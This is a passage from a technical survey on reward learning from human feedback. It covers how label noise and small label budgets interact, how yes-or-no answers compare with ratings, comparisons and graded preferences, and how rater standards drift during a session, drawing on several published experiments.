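The formula leaves out three effects that make noise worse when labels are few. One is that a flexible model can memorise wrong labels. In the extreme case, a model gives each new clip the label of the most similar clip in its training data. If 14% of the labels are flipped, it will be wrong 14% of the time even when the two clips deserve the same label. If it takes a majority vote among nine similar clips that all deserve the same label, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time. A dataset of 20,000 clips may well contain nine close matches, but in a dataset of 200 the ninth most similar clip could show something quite different. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit the wrong labels later, which suggests stopping training early. But choosing when to stop usually requires setting aside labels for checking,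 and a small project has few to spare.

Small projects are also less able to correct for flipped labels. A project with 20,000 labels could repeat 5% of them, or 1,000, and know its agreement rate to within 3 percentage points. A correction based on only 20 repeats is little better than a guess.

Early errors can also affect what the rater sees later. Suppose a few wrong labels among the first 50 cause the reward model to score hovering over the button highly. The policy will start to hover, and the next batch of clips will show mostly hovering and very few presses. The rater can still correct the mistake by marking those clips "bad", but this uses up labels that were meant for distinguishing good presses from poor ones. If the project has no queries left by then, the mistake stays. The formula doesn't include this effect because it assumes a fixed sample of clips.

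### Experiments that vary only the noise

Simulated raters let researchers set the error rate exactly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of such raters, *B-Pref*, and later studies use its five types of error. A "stochastic" rater chooses between clips with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, a "mistake" rater sometimes gives the opposite answer, and a "myopic" rater puts more weight on the end of a clip. Of the other two, one skips some queries and the other calls similar clips equal.

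In the formula, mistakes lower r, skipped queries lower n, and myopia adds to b, because a myopic rater favours clips that end well no matter how many labels the project buys. An algorithm's average score across all five is therefore a poor guide to which problem it handles well. The researchers also chose the error rates, so the benchmark can show how an algorithm responds to a given amount of noise but not how much noise to expect from people.

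Metz and colleagues tested noise on six forms of feedback, each with 10,000 simulated items. To make the forms comparable, they added noise to the underlying rewards and derived the feedback from the noisy values. A comparison flipped only if the noise reversed the order of its two clips, which mostly affects close pairs. Ratings from 1 to 10 received random errors that stayed within the scale. Descriptions assign a value to a kind of situation. As noise increased, ratings and comparisons lost the most correlation with the true reward and descriptions lost the least, possibly because a description applies to a single moment, whereas a rating covers up to 50 steps and the reward model must infer which steps mattered.

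The trained policies often did well even when the reward model had become much less accurate, and moderate noise sometimes improved them. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise on close pairs makes the model learn mostly from pairs with a clear difference. Some of the improvements could also be luck, since there were only three training runs per noise level. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was a poor predictor of how well the policy did, so a drop in correlation doesn't necessarily mean the robot will perform worse.

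These results offer little reassurance about a project with 200 labels. At a flip rate of 30%, 10,000 comparisons are still worth about 1,600 clean ones, eight times as many as the button-pressing project has even before noise reduces their value. Metz and colleagues varied the amount of feedback in a separate test, but did not vary the noise in it. Comparisons held up relatively well when there were few of them, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The test may understate what ratings and descriptions can do, because the smaller datasets kept the rating boundaries and groups of situations that the researchers had computed from the full dataset. Their way of adding noise may also underestimate human error, as they acknowledge, because a misclick can reverse an obvious comparison as easily as a close one.

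*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured win rates on two tasks at different levels of noise. A win rate above 50% means that training on the preferences improved the model. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, and only completely random labels made the model worse than before. Xu and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce performance by 30%, which holds only at the highest noise rates.

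The retained information helps to explain this pattern. Flips multiply the sampling error by 1.6 at a rate of 10%, by 6 at 30% and by 100 at 45%. A large dataset has so little sampling error that even a sixfold increase may go unnoticed. At a flip rate of 45%, the 64,832 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project would still be worth about 650 clean ones, while 200 labels would be worth 2. Gao and colleagues varied the noise rate but not the number of labels, so their results can't show where the steep part of the curve begins for a small dataset. Going by the formula, it probably begins at a much lower noise rate.

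They also found that three types of noise did about equal harm at the same rate, and concluded that the rate of noise matters more than the type. This conclusion is unlikely to hold for consistent errors, such as always preferring the longer answer, because a large dataset averages out only random errors.

### Varying noise and budget together

Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, come closest to testing the question directly. They study methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and use the language model's own probabilities as the reward. They measure error as the share of new comparisons in which the preferred reply doesn't get the higher reward.

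Their theory assumes that the examples form two groups with opposite preferences, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the groups are far enough apart, the error stays close to zero as long as the flip rate satisfies

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(log N / N) )

where N is the number of examples and γ measures how tightly each group clusters. Moving ε to the other side and squaring shows that N(1 − 2ε)² has to exceed a threshold that depends on γ and grows only with the logarithm of N. This is the same n·r as in the error formula, though Im and Li arrived at it by a different route. Once the flip rate gets close to 50%, the error rises in an almost straight line towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

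Im and Li then checked the theory on 512-dimensional artificial data, training a simple linear model on 200, 600 or 2,000 examples. For each size, they raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 points and averaged 100 runs. Accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates and faster at high ones, and models trained on more examples stayed accurate up to higher flip rates. This supports the claim that a small budget makes noise more harmful. The experiment does not test memorisation, because the linear model trained only briefly. It also does not test early errors that change which examples come next, because the examples were fixed in advance.

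They also trained versions of the language model Llama on statements about two attitudes, but here they varied only the noise. Accuracy held up better for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were also farther apart for the first attitude. The separation depends on the model as well as the data. It was largest in an instruction-tuned version with 8 billion parameters, which tolerated noise best, and smallest in a version with 3 billion, which tolerated it worst.

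This result is compatible with the calculation showing that clear-cut pairs lose a larger share of their information than close ones, because the two concern different tasks. Im and Li ask only which of two replies is better, and when the groups are far apart, even a badly estimated boundary puts most examples on the correct side. The Fisher information measures how well the model can learn the size of the gap. A reward model that only has to reject obvious failures can therefore be trained on noisier labels than one that has to compare a fast but rough button press with a slow and careful one.

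### A wrong model of preference

The formula that links rewards to answers can also introduce bias. The usual version of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare the clips' total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip a car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

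Researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people in a simple delivery game, where a van moves across a grid, earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. A preference model based on regret predicted people's answers somewhat better than one based on total reward, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. To test smaller budgets, the researchers randomly split the comparisons into up to 100 equal parts and trained on each separately. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model when each part had about 18 to 90 comparisons, and both models always did so with about 180 or more.

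This seems to contradict the error formula, which predicts that bias matters most when labels are plentiful. One explanation is that the test measures whether the policy passes a threshold. With few labels, bias and sampling error together can push the policy below it, while with many labels the bias alone is too small to do so in such a simple game. The wrong preference formula also adds noise, because when people base an answer on where the van ends up, a model that uses only the total reward within the clip treats part of that answer as random. The bias persisted at larger budgets, since the regret model's average score was still almost always higher.

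In other cases, no number of comparisons removes the bias. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. If two points are added to every step, the penalty becomes a reward, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Comparing total reward between clips of equal length gives the same result under both reward functions, because the extra points cancel out. Knox and colleagues also saw the total-reward model fail on their human data. Without a second batch of comparisons, collected specifically to help that model, the resulting policy did worse than one that moved at random.

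The experiment with people varied the budget but not the noise. A simulated test on 100 versions of the game varied both, but used only two noise settings. Simulated raters either always chose the better clip or chose randomly with probabilities set by the preference model. The regret model did better at every dataset size in both settings. Because each model learned from answers it had generated, the test shows how informative the two kinds of answer are, but not what happens when raters choose differently from how the model assumes.

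The delivery game result is encouraging for the button-pressing project, because about 180 real comparisons were always enough. However, that reward function had only six weights to learn, and the researchers had explained the scoring to the participants beforehand. A neural network that learns from video has far more to learn, so its c will be larger and the same number of labels will leave a larger sampling error.

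### Accepting some bias to reduce sampling error

A project can sometimes lower its total error by accepting a little bias. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* provides an example with 30 simulated users, each of whom gave 50 or 100 good-or-bad labels, depending on the robot. Training a separate reward model for each user avoids bias from other people's preferences but leaves each model with very few labels. A single model trained on everyone's labels has 30 times as many, but it does not account for differences between users. The paper instead groups users with similar preferences and trains one reward model per group.

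With clean labels, three or five groups gave higher user satisfaction than either extreme on all four robots. This advantage largely remained when errors of the B-Pref types altered 16% or 28% of the labels. If all the altered labels were flips, a user's 50 labels at the 28% rate would be equivalent to about 10 clean ones, and a group of ten users would have the equivalent of almost 100. Some of the advantage may come from the unlabelled recordings that the method learns from before it uses any labels. The main test can't isolate the effect of budget, because the robot changed along with the increase from 50 to 100 labels, but the study also raised the number of labels per user in a separate analysis.

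A project with a single rater can't group raters, but it can make a similar trade by giving the reward model less to learn. The button-pressing project, for example, could score each clip on a few measurements, such as how far the button moved and how hard the arm pushed, and learn only the weight of each. This takes far fewer labels than training a neural network on video, so the project could learn more from its 200. But the reward model couldn't learn anything the rater cares about that the measurements don't capture.

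## Choosing between yes-or-no answers, comparisons and rating scales

A project can also get more information from each judgment by asking for a finer answer. A rating from 0 to 10 can separate an excellent button press from an adequate one, while both count as "good" in a yes-or-no answer. But people are less consistent when they give finer answers. A rater who calls a clip "good" twice may well give it a 7 the first time and an 8 the second. Asking for finer answers is worthwhile only if the extra detail outweighs the extra error.

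### Ratings and yes-or-no answers on the same clips

In the button-pressing study by Yu and colleagues, a second group of 45 workers rated the same 100 clips from 0 to 10. Each clip showed one movement of the arm, and the clips ran in order through six attempts, three of them successful. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand all failed to notice the repetition. Rating sessions averaged 29 minutes 56 seconds, only 34 seconds longer than sessions with yes-or-no answers.

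On average, the workers repeated 25.2% of their ratings exactly, 58.2% to within one point and 77.7% to within two points. Exact agreement is far below the 76.3% for yes-or-no answers, but the difference is no longer significant with a tolerance of two points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap vanishes if small mismatches are allowed, but a wider tolerance also raises chance agreement. With a tolerance of two points, chance agreement is 40% if workers use all 11 values and 59% if they use only seven neighbouring ones. The table corrects for chance with the κ formula, assuming that workers use the available values equally often.

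| Answer | Observed agreement | Chance, 11 values | κ | Chance, 7 values | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Rating, exact | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 | 14% | 0.13 |
| Rating, within 1 | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 | 39% | 0.32 |
| Rating, within 2 | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 | 59% | 0.45 |

If two ratings within two points of each other count as agreement, ratings look more reliable than yes-or-no answers when workers use the whole scale, but less reliable when they use seven values. Agreement rates alone are therefore not enough to determine which form is more reliable.

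Estimating the size of the error in points is more useful. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the exact matches imply a standard deviation of 1.1 points for a single rating, and the matches within two points imply 1.5. The estimates differ because large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, probably because some workers were less careful than others. An error of about 1.3 points could also explain the yes-or-no result. If the clips' true values were spread evenly over six points around the threshold for "good", an error of that size would change about 24% of yes-or-no answers. Both groups' impressions of the clips may have been equally unsteady, and the finer scale may only have made this easier to see.

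If so, a yes-or-no answer discards much of the information in a rating. Suppose the rater forms the same noisy impression whichever question is asked, and answers "good" whenever that impression is above a threshold. For a clip exactly at the threshold, the yes-or-no answer has 64% of the Fisher information of a rating. The share falls to 44% for a clip 1.3 points away and to 13% for one 2.6 points away, because the answer doesn't show how far the impression was from the threshold.

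Rounding to whole points loses much less information. It adds about 5% to the error variance, while a five-point scale over the same range would add about 30%. An 11-point scale therefore captures nearly everything this rater can express, and a 100-point scale would capture almost nothing more.

This calculation treats the ratings as evenly spaced, but Yu and colleagues point out that the distance from 5 to 7 may feel different from the distance from 3 to 5. Workers' standards also shifted between the two showings. The average rating changed by more than half a point for 41 of the 45 workers who gave ratings, and the share of "good" answers changed by more than 5 percentage points for 33 of the other 45. Chance accounts for more of the second count, because a worker who changes 24 answers at random will exceed the 5-percentage-point threshold about 30% of the time. Random errors of 1.3 points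 would almost never move the average of 100 ratings by half a point.

A significance test found a shift in 27 of the workers who gave ratings and 15 of those who gave yes-or-no answers. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that ratings are more sensitive to changes in the rater. This sensitivity can be an advantage if project staff monitor for such changes, because a shift distorts yes-or-no answers even when it is hard to detect in them.

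The researchers also checked how well each kind of answer tracked three quantities that robot-learning algorithms estimate from feedback, such as how much better an action is than the usual one in that situation. The rank correlations did not differ significantly, with p-values from 0.75 to 0.97. But the two kinds of answer may not be equally good, because with 45 people per group, such a test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

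### Turning ratings into a sign and a weight

Many algorithms for learning from live feedback expect a positive number for good behaviour and a negative one for bad. Ratings from 0 to 10 have no such dividing line, and raters would put it in different places. Yu and colleagues' solution is a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which sorts each person's ratings into a "good" and a "bad" group as they arrive:

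1. Of the first 20 ratings, those above the average go into the good group and the rest into the bad group.
2. For each later rating, the program tries both groups and keeps the choice that leaves the groups farther apart. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one group into the other.
3. The rating gets a weight that depends on where it lies relative to the averages of the two groups.
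4. If the rating lies within three standard deviations of both averages, the program swaps the groups' most doubtful members. The lowest good rating becomes bad and the highest bad rating becomes good, unless the new rating is itself one of these extremes.

The learning algorithm then receives the weight with a plus or minus sign. Let M be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the two averages, and m the share between the group's own average and the rating. The weight is

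1 + M + m, if the rating lies on the far side of its group's average from the other group

1 − M + m, if it lies on the side towards the other group

For example, suppose the good ratings are spread evenly from 5 to 10 and the bad ones from 0 to 5, so the averages are 7.5 and 2.5 and M is 0.5. A 9 then gets a weight of 1.8 and an 8 gets 1.6, but a 7 gets 0.6 and a 6 gets 0.8, even though the 6 is closer to the bad group. This seems to defeat the purpose of the weights, so the second formula may contain a misprint. Anyone who builds the filter should check that the weight falls as a rating approaches the other group.

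To test STEADY, the researchers trained a separate policy on each worker's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Policies trained with STEADY averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on yes-or-no answers and 5.1 more than those trained on raw ratings (with 5 subtracted, so that low ratings became negative). Two simpler ways of turning the ratings into "good" and "bad" gave little or no improvement over the raw ratings. A fixed cut-off at 5 scored 5.0 points below STEADY, and a moving average of 20 ratings scored 6.1 below it.

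The raw ratings therefore did about a point worse than yes-or-no answers, and any benefit from the finer scale depended on the processing. It is unclear which part of the processing helped, because STEADY sets both the sign and the weight, and Yu and colleagues did not test the signs alone. The gain may come from a better dividing line rather than from information about how good each clip was. They also developed and tested the filter on the same ratings from one task, in which half the attempts succeeded. Early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, the starting rule would label the least bad failures as good.

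### When comparisons are more accurate than ratings

Comparing two items requires neither a dividing line between yes and no nor an evenly spaced scale. If people compared items by scoring each one and subtracting, ratings would contain at least as much information as comparisons, because scores of 7 and 5 for two clips would also show which is better.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption on seven tasks, each with 100 online workers. Some workers entered a number for each item, such as a person's age in a photograph, and others chose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted ties as half an error. The last two tasks in the table have no correct answers, so their error rates show how often workers disagreed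 with each other.

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, derived from numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
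| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparisons had lower error on every task than comparisons derived from workers' numbers. Differences in severity between workers can't explain this, because both numbers in a derived comparison came from the same worker. Rounding may explain some of it, since two items with the same rounded number count as half an error. The gap is largest for distances, where a person may know which two cities are farther apart without having any idea of the mileage. It is small for relevance and taglines, which are closer to the judgments needed to train a reward model.

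The times are for a whole task, and the comparison version showed the same items in pairs, so workers may have given only about half as many answers. If so, comparisons were clearly faster per answer only for distances and spelling.

A lower error rate still doesn't decide the matter, because a comparison gives only one of two possible answers while a rating gives one of many. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated the error that remains after combining n answers about d items, spread evenly over the items or pairs. If a rating has a random error with standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error per item is

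d σ_c² / n

For comparisons they used the Thurstone model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model in which the rater sees the gap between the items plus a normal error with standard deviation σ_o. They proved that the error of the best possible method, in the worst case, lies between

0.0008 κ d σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) d σ_o² / n

Here κ stands for Φ(2B/σ_o) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the largest possible distance between an item's score and the average. It is not the agreement measure also written as κ. With many answers, the estimates from both forms of question improve at the same rate as n grows, so the better form is the one with sufficiently low noise.

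The proof only loosely bounds how low the error in a comparison must be. Since κ is at most 0.25, comparisons are certain to be better only if the error in a rating is at least nine times the error in a comparison. Ratings are certain to be better only if the error in a comparison is at least 70 times the error in a rating. Almost any real project falls between these two thresholds.

A rough calculation gives a more practical limit for items of similar quality. A comparison of two nearly equal items provides Fisher information of 0.64/σ_o² about the gap between them. With the comparisons spread over all pairs, the average squared error is then about 0.79dσ_o²/n, which is lower than the error for ratings if

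σ_o < 1.13 σ_c

If a rater scored both items and subtracted one score from the other, σ_o would be 1.41σ_c. Direct comparison therefore has to be at least 20% less noisy than subtraction to be worth using instead of ratings, or 44% less noisy if a comparison takes twice as long as a rating.

If we assume that every pair in a task has the same gap, we can convert the error rates in the table into noise levels. On this crude assumption, comparing directly was 6% less noisy than subtracting ratings for taglines, 14% for relevance and 15% for ages, which is too little to justify comparisons. It was about 40% less noisy for circles and piano notes, and more than that for spelling and distances. Of these four tasks, only spelling and distances would justify comparisons that took twice as long. Shah and colleagues also found, after fitting their models to the data, that comparisons gave better final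 estimates only on tasks where the comparisons had low enough noise.

Comparisons also have to link the items together. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows how the choice of pairs affects the total squared error for d items and n comparisons. If the project compares every item with one common reference item, the error grows with d²/n. If it compares each item only with the next one in a chain, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n, because small mistakes add up along the chain. Ratings don't have this problem, but they rely on the rater using the scale consistently.

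Two other papers appear to disagree about whether ratings or comparisons are better. *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) proves that a suitable method using ratings always beats every method that uses only the ranking, even without assumptions about how people choose their numbers. This is a good reason to keep the numbers in existing ratings, but the proof doesn't cover cases where people compare more accurately than they rate. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) favours comparisons over a majority vote among several people's labels, so it has little bearing on a project with one rater.

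### Asking how much better

A graded comparison combines a comparison with a rating scale, for instance by letting the rater show on a slider how much better one option is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* studies this for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. If the rater makes no errors, the answer "A is better" rules out all the weights that would make B better, while a slider position determines the size of the gap between A and B relative to the largest gap that the rater distinguishes.

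In the study's simulations, the slider ran from −1 (B much better) to 1 (A much better), and simulated users placed it with a random error. The alternative was a three-way choice between A, B and "about equal". In a driving task with ten features, ten slider answers were about as informative as 20 three-way choices when the error had a standard deviation of 0.1. With randomly selected queries, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.67 after ten slider answers and 0.63 after 20 choices. With queries selected for their expected information, the similarities were 0.81 and 0.79. When the standard deviation rose to 0.3, all methods did worse. Slider answers still gave better estimates of the weights, but they had almost no advantage in predicting new answers.

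These simulations could hardly have favoured the three-way choice, because they produced each one by rounding a noisy slider position. Shah and colleagues tested the same assumption about human judgment for ratings and rejected it. Real users were also noisier than in either simulation, with a best-fitting error of 0.35 in a pilot with three people. This would be 1.75 points on a scale from 0 to 10, fairly close to the 1.3 points estimated for the button-pressing ratings.

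The researchers then asked people to train a robot to serve a drink the way they liked it, with 18 participants in one experiment and 14 in another. After ten queries, models trained on slider answers predicted new answers better than models trained on three-way choices. Their log-likelihood over ten new slider answers, where values closer to zero are better, was −36 compared with −51 when the queries were random, and −29 compared with −46 when the queries were chosen to be informative. The advantage remained when the test included three-way choices. But the predictions were still poor. If these are natural logarithms, giving each of the slider's 21 positions equal probability would score about −30.

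Participants did not notice any benefit from the slider in the robot's behaviour. On a five-point scale, they rated the final route 3.6 with the slider and 3.9 with three-way choices when queries were random. When queries were selected for information, they rated it 4.5 with the slider and 4.2 with three-way choices. Neither difference was significant. The task may have been too easy, since a robot can find a good route without knowing exactly how much worse the others are. Participants also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease 3.8 and 3.6 in the two experiments, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the three-way choice.

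### Ties and a few grades of preference

A project can avoid a slider by offering a few grades, such as "better", "slightly better" and "about the same". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the team behind the language model Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. They propose to keep all the answers by giving each grade a number Z between 0 and 1. The loss for a comparison is then

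loss = −Z ln P(A preferred) − (1 − Z) ln P(B preferred)

A tie is labelled Z = 0.5, giving half a vote to each side, as Christiano and colleagues do. For "slightly better", Liu and colleagues suggest Z = 0.75 and would tell raters that the phrase means 75% of people would prefer A. Their theory assumes that the labels are right on average, whichever grades are used.

Labels with more than two options help because they can have smaller random errors. Suppose 80% of people would prefer A. A yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If raters can also choose a tie, the label might be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. If raters could give any grade from 0 to 1 and all gave 0.8, the variance would be zero.

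Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small language models as reward models on labels simulated by a much larger reward model. On a benchmark that differed from the training data, the smaller model's accuracy was 76.7% with two possible answers, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The other model's accuracy was 82.4% with two and 85.8% with either three or five. Most of the gain came from adding a tie as the third answer. On data similar to the training set, the differences were well under one percentage point.

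These figures are probably too favourable for real raters. Each simulated label was one of the two grades nearest to the true probability, so the simulated rater never called a close pair "much better", as real people do. The earlier finding that people repeat "slightly better" answers less often also suggests that the middle grades are the least stable. And a single rater's persistent bias won't cancel out the way a crowd's biases might.

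A second experiment kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on the different benchmark showed no consistent trend between 0% and 75% ties, but it collapsed when all the labels were ties, because a reward model can fit such data by giving everything the same score. Ties also made the models less overconfident. Without ties, the larger model ordered 94% of similar pairs correctly, but its loss against the true probabilities was 6.5, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% on every pair. With 25% ties, its loss fell to 0.60. A small project should therefore keep the ties it gets, but it has no reason to seek out more.

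### The same people rating and comparing

The studies so far mostly used different raters for each form of question or simulated the raters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer-science course both score and compare replies. The 720 conversations each had two possible replies from a language model. In one session the raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, and in another they chose between the two replies and said whether the difference was small or large. Two people judged each conversation in both ways.

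The study found no evidence that comparisons were more reliable than scores. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from scores, two raters had the same preference 54% of the time, compared with 59% for direct comparisons. But direct comparisons also led to more contradictions, where one rater preferred A and the other B (19%, compared with 14% for scores), partly because scores allowed more ties. After correction for chance, agreement was almost the same, at 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for comparisons.

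This is a fair test of rater effort, because the raters read the same two replies either way. Scoring the replies required twice as many answers but also showed whether both were good or both were bad, which a comparison does not show.

Raters' scores matched their own direct choices for 60% of the pairs, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that the two questions may measure different things. Random error could also explain some or all of the mismatches, because the raters never repeated a question in the same form.

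They also found that raters disagreed strongly about different conversations in each form of the question, with an overlap of only 25%. Careless answers could explain this low overlap, so it doesn't show that the form creates the ambiguity. With two raters per item, one careless answer can make a clear item look ambiguous, and such accidents would seldom affect the same item in more than one form.

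### A rule for choosing

A project should use the task to narrow the choice before measuring anything. If the policy only has to meet a clear standard, such as pressing the button fully, yes-or-no answers are the simplest option. They are most informative for clips close to that standard. If degrees of quality matter, the project needs ratings or comparisons. Comparisons alone can't show whether the best available clip is acceptable, so a project that uses them for a safety requirement must also ask some yes-or-no questions.

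A comparison requires watching two clips instead of one, so long clips favour ratings unless the rater finds comparing much easier. Workers in the button-pressing study spent about nine seconds on each three-second clip, including the instructions. If a comparison only adds another three seconds of viewing, it takes 12 seconds, and half an hour is enough for about 200 ratings or 150 comparisons. If the clips last 30 seconds and answering still takes six seconds, a rating takes 36 seconds and a comparison 66. Comparisons are more useful when several raters differ in severity, because each rater's severity cancels out within a pair.

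Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both comparisons and ratings on a few items with known answers. The robot project could use clips in which a sensor recorded how far the button moved. Comparisons are better per answer if comparing two items directly is at least 20% less noisy than subtracting one rating from the other. This threshold rises towards 44% as the time needed for a comparison approaches twice the time for a rating. But with only 20 pilot answers in each form, it would be hard to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 30%, so a small project should change its first choice only if the pilot shows a very large difference.

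How much detail to request depends on the number of comparisons. With only 10 or 20, it is worth offering "slightly better" and "much better" as answers if the rater can use them without much effort. With thousands, ordinary comparisons with a tie option are usually enough, because sampling error is already small and a confusing scale could add bias.

The button-pressing project has short clips, one rater and 200 judgments. If it matters how well the robot presses the button, ratings from 0 to 10 are a reasonable choice, because they take about as long as yes-or-no answers and keep more detail. The project should also ask the rater for the lowest rating that counts as a pass, so that the software doesn't have to estimate it. If only success matters, yes-or-no answers are the safer choice, because raw ratings did slightly worse in the experiment.

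## Keeping standards steady over a rating session

A 6 at the start of a session may mean something different from a 6 at the end. In the button-pressing study, many workers' average ratings changed between the two showings by more than random error could explain, even though the session lasted only half an hour. The best remedy for drift depends on its cause. A break may help a rater who is tired, but not one who expects more because the robot has improved.

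### Why standards move

Raters are still learning the task during the first few dozen clips. They find out how good and how bad the robot can be, and adjust their use of the scale. Later they get tired, pay less attention and may choose whichever answer takes the least thought. Raters also compare each clip with the one before, so a mediocre button press looks worse straight after an excellent one. They expect more of a policy as it improves, so they mark down behaviour they praised earlier.

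MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran an experiment on this last cause. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells of a grid. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two runs, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every group saw the dog take the detour.

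People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that third run an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the "alright" dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. The largest difference, 28 points, would be almost 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since everyone had watched only two short runs. Rising expectations explain only part of the pattern, because people who had seen the good dog were no harsher than those who had seen the "alright" one. Perhaps watching the same detour for the third time annoyed people as much as watching a good dog get worse. Ratings also varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of more than 20 points.

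MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people judge an action against what the policy usually does. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the total expected when the policy chooses the first action too. As the policy improves, V(s) rises and the same action receives less praise. Once the policy always chooses the best action, that action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero and the praise stops. A reward model that treated such feedback as a fixed score would learn to score a perfect button press as neutral.

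The COACH algorithm avoids the problem of a rater's changing standard by using each piece of feedback directly as an advantage to update the policy. But it doesn't produce a reward model, so it can't keep training the policy after the rater stops giving feedback. A project that needs a reward model has to keep the rater's standard steady or correct for its drift.

### Signs of drift in the data

Each cause should leave a different trace, provided that the project records the order and time of every answer:

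| Cause | Pattern in the ratings | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Large changes early on, then little change | The shift is smaller if the rater practises first |
| Fatigue | More errors and longer runs of the same answer late in the session | The rater recovers after a break |
| Contrast | Lower ratings after a good clip, higher ratings after a poor one | The pattern remains when the clips are in random order |
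| Rising expectations | Lower ratings for the same clip as the policy improves | The decline disappears if the rater sees only old recordings |

In practice, different causes of drift can look alike in the data. MacGlashan and colleagues note that in earlier studies people gave less feedback as training went on. They may have been tired or had less to correct.

Runs of identical answers are one sign that needs careful interpretation. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, over roughly ten weeks. Most tweets were positive, negative or neutral. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two students but weaker for the third. Over the same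 period, the students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The researchers suspect that the students had begun to label with little attention.

Some of these runs would occur anyway. If the labels come in random order and label i has share pᵢ, then

average run length ≈ 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. The late runs were therefore only slightly longer than a careful rater would produce, and a few batches with more negative tweets could explain the difference. A project that monitors run lengths should compare them with the average this formula gives for each batch's mix of labels.

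Speed was an even poorer sign. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The best predictor of disagreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Day-to-day shifts in each student's standard would explain this. But the later batches also had the longest gaps, so anything else that got worse over the ten weeks would produce the same result. The students may also have been sitting together and talking when they labelled the 901 tweets in the under-a-minute group, which would have raised their agreement.

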